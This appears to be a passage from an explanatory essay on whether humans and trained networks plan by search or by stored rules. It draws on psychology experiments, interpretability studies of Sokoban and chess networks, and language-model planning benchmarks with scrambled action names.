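Wentworth's post on general-purpose search was partly a reply to Vendrov. Vendrov agreed in the comments that methods such as relaxation, which produce new heuristics for each problem, were a strong reason to expect learned algorithms that resemble A*, despite the extra computation. With good heuristics, a search may examine few enough candidates to be practical when computation is limited. Vendrov also accepted the argument that search can call itself on subproblems, but only for networks that reuse their parameters over time, and so not for transformers.

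Vendrov still rejected the compactness argument. Training often includes weight decay, which penalizes the sum of a network's squared parameters rather than the length of its description. A thousand parameters of 0.01 have a sum of squares of 0.1, whereas a single parameter of 1 has a sum of 1, so weight decay penalizes the thousand less. Vendrov added that if most parameters were free to vary, engineers should be able to shrink a model like GPT-3 by a factor of 10 to 100, but that in practice performance dropped sharply beyond a factor of about two.

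Lucius Bushnaq replied that a network would already be a strong case of compactness if half its directions of change were free. Changing one parameter may also require changing others to compensate, so there may be no parameter that an engineer can simply delete. Bushnaq's calculations suggested that training favors networks with fewer independent features, which is a kind of simplicity but perhaps not shortness. Vendrov said a proof that the two pressures are roughly equivalent would be decisive, but the exchange ended without one.

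The two sides also meant different things by "search". Vendrov meant a process that evaluates many candidates before returning the best, which is narrower than Wentworth's definition. A network that immediately proposes one good plan for any goal would count as search only under Wentworth's definition. In the discussion under his post, Vendrov described search as a continuum, one end of which is rules that map situations directly to actions.

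*Searching for Search* suggests placing an agent on this continuum by asking where its bits of optimization come from. Choosing a particular sequence of forty actions from 290 operators takes about 327 bits. The dispatcher's rule has all of them stored, while a blind search has to produce them as it runs. If stored knowledge narrows each step to two plausible actions, it supplies 287 bits and leaves 40 for the search. By this measure, an agent can rely mostly on stored heuristics and still search through about a trillion sequences.

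### Deadlines, inexact models and a large world

An embedded agent's deadlines favor stored rules, especially if the same emergencies recur. But many agents have quiet periods in which they can plan ahead and store the results. Wentworth counted this as a general-purpose technique, because the same subproblems come up on the way to many different goals. A driver who has worked out how to get from the depot to the highway doesn't have to plan that part of later trips. Deadlines can therefore favor an agent that turns its plans into rules over one that has only a planner or only a fixed set of rules.

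Inexact models limit how far ahead a planner can usefully plan. If a driver's model predicts each step correctly 95% of the time, a five-step plan goes exactly as predicted 77% of the time, but a forty-step plan only 13%. The driver can make shorter plans and revise them often. A rule that responds to what the driver sees needs no explicit predictions, but it can be harder to correct when a road closes.

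The theorem of Richens and colleagues also limits the advantage of stored rules. An agent that reliably achieves many kinds of long-term goals must have a policy that encodes accurate predictions, whether or not it plans. In an environment that nobody can learn to model accurately, stored rules cannot guarantee success at such goals either, and the agent has to keep learning as it acts. Rules have a clearer advantage when the goals are immediate or all of one kind.

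An agent much smaller than its world cannot store a complete model of it, but it may not need one. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that a model only has to capture the properties that matter for its purpose. A delivery driver's map can leave out the color of the houses. But if it also leaves out that location 7 has no exit, even a perfect search will produce a bad plan.

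Ruthenis sees the size of the world as a reason to expect general planners. Predicting a society particle by particle would take a computer larger than Earth, so an agent has to think in terms of larger objects such as people, governments and markets. Each kind follows its own rules, so an agent that keeps discovering new kinds needs a general way to learn their rules and plan with them.

*social agency*, an essay written in 2023 and posted in 2026, draws the opposite conclusion. It argues that modeling the wider world is intractable for the brain's learning algorithms, and that human planning is a collection of habits learned from other people. Students, for example, may apply to college because it is the normal thing to do, not because they have compared the consequences of different lives. Over thousands of years, people copied the habits of those who succeeded, so the habits came to look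 like pursuit of long-term goals. The essay relies heavily on introspection, and it concedes that people can build a limited form of general planning from these habits.

Copying explains the spread of a useful plan better than its origin. A commenter on Vendrov's post objected that people built steam engines without first breeding generations of better steam-engine engineers. Cultural trial and error is much faster than breeding, but someone still has to make the first attempt, and an attempt at a steam engine has to get many parts right at once.

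## What people and trained networks do

An agent that plans and an agent that follows good rules can make the same moves, so success at a task is weak evidence of how the agent chose its moves. To tell the two apart, psychologists design tasks in which looking ahead and following a rule lead to different choices. With neural networks, researchers can also look for a plan inside the network, change it, and see whether the behavior changes.

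### Where people stop searching

Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012), in *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, had 46 volunteers move among six boxes on a screen. From each box, they could press one of two keys, each of which always led to the same next box and the same gain or loss. Participants tried to earn as much as possible in a fixed number of moves, from two to eight. Eight moves allow 256 sequences. On half the trials, they had to plan the whole sequence in their heads before making any move.

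Some moves brought a large loss but could lead to a gain of 140 points. For one group the large loss was also 140 points, and people could safely ignore every sequence containing it, because another sequence was always just as good. For the other two groups the large loss was 100 or 70 points. Losing 70 and then gaining 140 leaves a person 70 points ahead, so ignoring such sequences meant giving up points. People in all three groups still ignored them to about the same degree.

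A statistical model that examines every sequence of moves to the end matched 77% of people's choices. The best model matched 91%. It can stop examining a sequence after any move, which is called pruning, but it is more likely to do so after a large loss. Of the 46 participants, 40 showed this greater tendency to prune after large losses. Participants also weighted losses about 1.4 times as heavily as equal gains, but that did not explain the pruning.

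The best model also needed a stored preference. Reaching one box was usually worth losing 20 points, because the next move from there brought the large gain. With one move left, people could no longer collect that gain, and the other key would have earned them 20 points, but they still went to the box about 40% of the time.

A model based only on habits learned from past rewards fit people's choices far worse than models with lookahead, so these people were searching. But a fixed reaction to losses determined where they stopped searching, and attraction to a familiar box sometimes overrode the result. The task had only 12 possible transitions, and a good statistical fit doesn't prove that the brain carries out the model's steps.

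*Rational use of cognitive resources in human planning* (Callaway, van Opheusden and colleagues, 2022) recorded some of the steps in people's planning. Participants used a mouse to uncover what different locations were worth before choosing a route, so their clicks showed what they considered and in what order. The researchers compared these clicks with the optimal resource-rational strategy, which is the best strategy when each mental operation carries a penalty. People changed how they planned to suit the environment. Their behavior was broadly consistent with the optimal strategy and did not match any single heuristic, although it departed from the optimum in systematic ways.

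This is evidence against one fixed rule for planning, but someone with several heuristics and a good sense of when to use each might produce similar clicks. Uncovering values with a mouse may also differ from imagining a route, where memory is a larger part of the effort.

People also seem to divide problems in ways that reduce how much they have to think. In *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, a model that picks subgoals to reduce the computation needed for planning predicted people's subgoals well in a large experiment.

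### Novices and experts

In *Expertise increases planning depth in humans* (2023), Bas van Opheusden, Ionatan Kuperwajs and colleagues found that more expert players of a version of four-in-a-row planned further ahead. This is the opposite of what we might expect if practice mainly replaced search with stored rules. The game uses a four-by-nine board and has about 1.2 × 10^16 unfinished positions, according to *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions*. The researchers estimated planning depth by fitting a search model to people's moves, and found that it increased with expertise both in the laboratory and among players of a mobile version.

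The experts also remembered and reconstructed features of the board more accurately. So practice improved both search and stored knowledge, and each may help the other, since a player who recognizes the important lines has fewer moves to examine at each step. Because planning depth can't be observed directly, the researchers inferred it from a fitted model, which they checked against response times and eye movements.

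Beginners search very little. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026) invented variations on tic-tac-toe with different board sizes, different numbers of pieces in a row, or unusual rules such as an extra move for the second player. In one experiment, 302 people played some of these games against each other for the first time. A model that looks one move ahead predicted their moves better than random choice or a model that searches about five moves deep. The one-move model scores each option by how much it advances the player's own line and blocks the opponent's, and usually picks one with a high score. It accounted for most of the moves in 32 of the 41 games.

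Another 238 people judged who was likely to win after only reading the rules. The same model, simulating about six quick games, explained 81% of the variation in their judgments, which is about as much as any model could, given how much people disagreed. The deep-search model explained 65%, although it examined about 500 times as many positions.

These novices could immediately act sensibly on a goal they had never seen. The scoring rule comes from the rules of each game, much as FF derives its estimates from a problem description, so a new goal requires no new training. But all the games resembled tic-tac-toe, and people may have carried over rules of thumb from it. The simple model did worse on games where completing a line loses, and habits from tic-tac-toe would mislead players in those games. Deeper search also fit about as well as the simple model late in a game, when fewer moves were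 left to consider.

### A planner inside a Sokoban network

In 2019 Arthur Guez and colleagues trained neural networks to play Sokoban by rewarding them for solving levels, without giving them a world model or a search procedure. Like a planner, the networks solved more levels with extra computing time before the first move. Because a complicated set of stored rules might also benefit from extra time, Bush, Chung and colleagues looked inside such a network for evidence of planning in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

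Each level has four boxes and four targets on an eight-by-eight grid. For every square, the researchers asked whether the agent would later push a box off it, and in which direction. They trained a probe, a very simple classifier, to predict the answer from the network's activity at that square alone. The probe has only 160 adjustable numbers, so it can't do much planning of its own. The same kind of probe trained on the picture of the board did far worse. The network had therefore computed information about future moves that is hard to read off the board.

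That isn't yet evidence of planning, because anyone who knows a dispatcher's rule can predict a driver's next ten stops even if the driver never thinks beyond the next one. Bush and colleagues therefore looked at how the predictions changed over time. Drawn as arrows on the board, the predictions formed routes that grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In some levels, the network first formed a short route that turned out to be blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, the predicted routes became more accurate.

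The best test of whether the agent used the plan, or whether the arrows were only a by-product, was to change the plan. The researchers built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They then altered the network's activity so that the probe would read "never" along the short route and the correct direction at the start of the long one. When the agent itself had to walk the route, it took the long way in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on which layer the researchers altered. When it had to push a box along the route, the figure was 56% to 81%. Random changes of similar size succeeded at most 34% of the time.

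A probe can predict behavior well even when the network doesn't use the information the probe reads. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) ran similar tests on harder levels in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. Their probe for box movements predicted at least 90% of pushes 50 steps in advance, and altering the activations it read changed the agent's action accordingly 49% of the time. A probe for the agent's own movements also predicted fairly well, but altering the activations it read had the intended effect only 7% of the time.

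The researchers also explained why the agent often walks in a circle near the start of a level without touching a box, even though every step carries a small penalty. Its internal plan improves faster during these circles than at other times. When the researchers made the agent wait for six steps first, about three-quarters of the early circles disappeared. They then trained versions with a smaller penalty for waiting than for moving, and these often waited instead of circling. Training had apparently taught the agent to get more thinking time before making a push that could not be undone.

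It is less clear whether the network searches, if searching means comparing several plans and choosing the best. Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that it does not. They found no record in the network of how good each plan was, and the levels where it needed more thinking time were not the ones where A* had to explore more states.

A later paper, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced much of the mechanism. The network keeps grids of numbers in which a high value means "push the box in this direction from this square". It builds a plan as follows:

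1. High values appear next to the boxes and the targets.
2. The network's weights extend these values one square at a time, which gives a route from each end.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a route and erase its last few steps, so that another route can take over.
4. If two routes compete for the same box, the one with the higher values suppresses the other.

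Wiping the stored values from the 59 grids that hold routes lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, while wiping the other 37 grids lowered it by 10.5%. The weights that extend a route encode where each push moves a box, so they amount to part of a world model. The network's computation looks much more like planning than a table of responses, even if no single step resembles A*.

The same weights can handle one kind of new goal, any new arrangement of the targets, because the procedure starts routes from wherever the targets are. The network trained only on 10-by-10 boards (including the outer walls), but it solved a level on a 40-by-40 board after the researchers made the weights that extend routes 1.4 times as strong. It often fails on larger boards, though. With a new output stage, the network in the 2024 study solved 64 of 484 levels that were larger than the training boards in both dimensions.

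But the goal of pushing boxes onto targets is built into the network's weights. A goal such as "stand in the corner and leave the boxes alone" gives it no target square from which to extend a route. The network has learned to plan in only one domain, so it falls short of the general-purpose search that Wentworth defined. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a version of Pac-Man and in a Sokoban network that doesn't reuse its layers, but they left open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

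### Chess without a search program

Chess programs have traditionally searched through positions before every move. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how well a network could play without searching. They took ten million human games and used the engine Stockfish to estimate the value of every legal move in every position, about 15 billion moves. They trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict these values. The network plays the move with the highest predicted value.

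The chess network reached a rating of 2895 against people in fast online games, which is grandmaster level. It could not have done this by memorizing positions, because almost every game soon reaches one that was not in the training data. This is a strong result for stored knowledge, but that knowledge came from search, since labeling the moves took the equivalent of 8,864 days of Stockfish's computing time.

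Search during play still helped the engines of that time. In the researchers' tournament, another program, Leela Chess Zero, was rated 2292 when its policy network chose moves on its own and 2858 when it ran 400 simulations per move. A player with that big a rating advantage would be expected to win about 96% of the points.

A network that plays without a search program may still look ahead internally. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines Leela's policy network on about 22,500 puzzles that it solved but a weaker network did not. Many begin with a sacrifice that pays off only later. The network keeps separate activity for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could test one square at a time.

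Researchers ran a chess network on a puzzle, then on a copy with a small change, such as an extra pawn, that made the winning move a bad one. They copied the activity for one square from the second run into the first. If the probability the network gave the winning move fell, the network had been using information stored at that square. The square where the player would move next, after the opponent's reply, mattered much more than most others. Replacing its activity in a late layer could lower the probability of the winning move from 50% to 13%. A probe could also identify that later move 92% of the time.

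So the network used information about a future move to choose the present one. The experiments covered only a few moves of look-ahead, in puzzles that the network had solved and that had one clearly best line. These results don't show that the network compares many lines or looks ahead in ordinary positions.

A network with a look-ahead mechanism may not act on its result. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read out the move the same network would have played if it had stopped at each of its 15 layers. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an earlier layer had the right move but the final output was wrong, and nearly half of these were forced checkmates. The look-ahead still worked in these puzzles, and the part of the network that predicts the winner rated the right move higher 97% of the time.

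The network's errors came from a learned preference for safe play. Of these puzzles, 87% involved a sacrifice, and the network usually chose a quiet move instead of the correct one. When the researchers altered its activity to weaken the preference, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles. People in the experiment by Huys and colleagues made a similar error when their reaction to a large loss kept them from a gain just beyond it. In both cases, planning and stored rules operated together, and a rule sometimes overrode planning when it should not have.

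### Scrambled names

A common worry about language models is that they are repeating what they have read about the standard planning domains. Researchers test this by scrambling the names. *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024) gives an example from the blocks world, in which "pick up" becomes "attack", "put down" becomes "succumb" and "holding" becomes "pain". The preconditions and effects stay the same, and so does every valid plan. A planner like LAMA never uses the meanings of the names, so it does exactly as well as before. A model that relies on what it has read about blocks should do worse.

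In that 2024 study, a model trained to produce plans solved none of the scrambled problems and often reverted to the action names of the ordinary blocks world.

In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested newer models on much harder problems. They generated 45 new problems in each of eight domains. The blocks world problems had up to 477 blocks, and some plans had more than 1,000 steps. The models had no tools, so they could not run code or call a planner. The planners had 30 minutes per problem on ordinary hardware. A separate program checked every plan. LAMA and GPT-5 performed equally well. The revised paper adds two winners of the 2023 planning competition, DecStar and Scorpion Maidu, and a 2026 model, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

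| Planner or model | Normal names (of 360) | Scrambled names (of 360) |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| DecStar | 227 | 227 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more problems than any of the planners. Scrambling lowered its score by only 6%, compared with 26% for GPT-5 and 41% for DeepSeek R1. Stronger models have come out since, so language models can probably do better now than these results show.

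The results differ widely between domains. With normal names, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 problems in Spanner, where LAMA solved 15, and 44 in Childsnack, where LAMA solved 18. Plans in both domains repeat the same pattern of actions. In Rovers it solved 16 to LAMA's 34, and in Sokoban 15 to LAMA's 21. Skill at finding and repeating a rule, combined with weakness at search, could explain these four results but not the one in Floortile, where a wrong move can be fatal and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 25 problems to LAMA's 10.

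Gemini 3.1 Pro recognized some familiar domains behind the scrambled names, but this does not seem to explain its success. Corrêa and colleagues found that, in its written reasoning, it regularly identified four of the eight domains from their structure, including Sokoban and the blocks world, and never identified the other four. If recognition explained its success, scrambling should have hurt much more in the unrecognized domains. Its score fell by 7 in both groups, from 141 to 134 in the unrecognized domains and from 104 to 97 in the recognized ones.

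So memory of particular domains probably doesn't explain most of the result, but the model still may not be searching. In the blocks world, its reasoning often followed the domain heuristic of putting every block on the table first, which works just as well if "stack" is called "overcome". The test can show that a model depends on familiar words, but it can't distinguish a model that searches from one that reads the operators, works out a suitable rule and applies it. Working out a rule is also a general ability, since it works in domains the model has not identified, but it will fail in domains where no simple rule exists.

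A drop in the score is also hard to interpret, because random strings are difficult to keep track of. A person who could solve the normal version might make more mistakes too. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much more reasoning for scrambled problems and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens (words or pieces of words).

Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) scrambled the names gradually in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*. In the blocks world, a language model's success rate fell from 67.5% with normal names to 40% when every predicate had a new one. The model attempted every problem, but more of its plans contained malformed actions or actions that were impossible at that point. These problems were small enough for breadth-first search to solve, so the result is weak evidence of what the strongest models can do. But it fits the idea that unfamiliar names cause mistakes in carrying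 out a plan, as well as removing useful memories.

### Plans, programs and outside planners

A language model can help solve a planning problem in several ways, and a high score means something different in each:

- **The model writes the plan.** This is what Corrêa and colleagues tested. Any search has to take place inside the network or in the reasoning it writes before answering.
- **The model writes a program.** The program may be a heuristic function or, as in GenePlan, a complete solver for one domain. An ordinary computer then runs it, and may examine millions of states for each problem.
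- **The model writes a problem description.** It turns a request in ordinary language into PDDL, the standard language for planning problems, and an outside planner finds the plan. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) distinguishes work of this kind from tests of whether models can plan themselves.

If a model describes a delivery problem correctly and the planner LAMA solves it, the result is evidence that the model can build a world model, but LAMA does the search. That distinction hardly matters to a company with packages to deliver, but it matters a great deal when judging what training can achieve, because people wrote LAMA.

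The planners in the comparison by Corrêa and colleagues ran on a single processor core with eight gigabytes of memory and typically solved a problem within seconds, while DeepSeek R1 needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of memory to run. A language model with limited computing resources may therefore do best to call a planner whenever it can describe the problem accurately.

Some systems try to save effort by giving easy problems to the language model and hard ones to a planner. Debnath and colleagues ranked problems with the relaxed estimate that adds up the steps needed for each goal separately. In three domains, its average rank correlation with the length of the shortest plan was 0.93, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. But renaming the predicates cut the language model's success by more than a third and left this estimate unchanged, so a system that relies on plan length alone will send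 some problems to the wrong solver.
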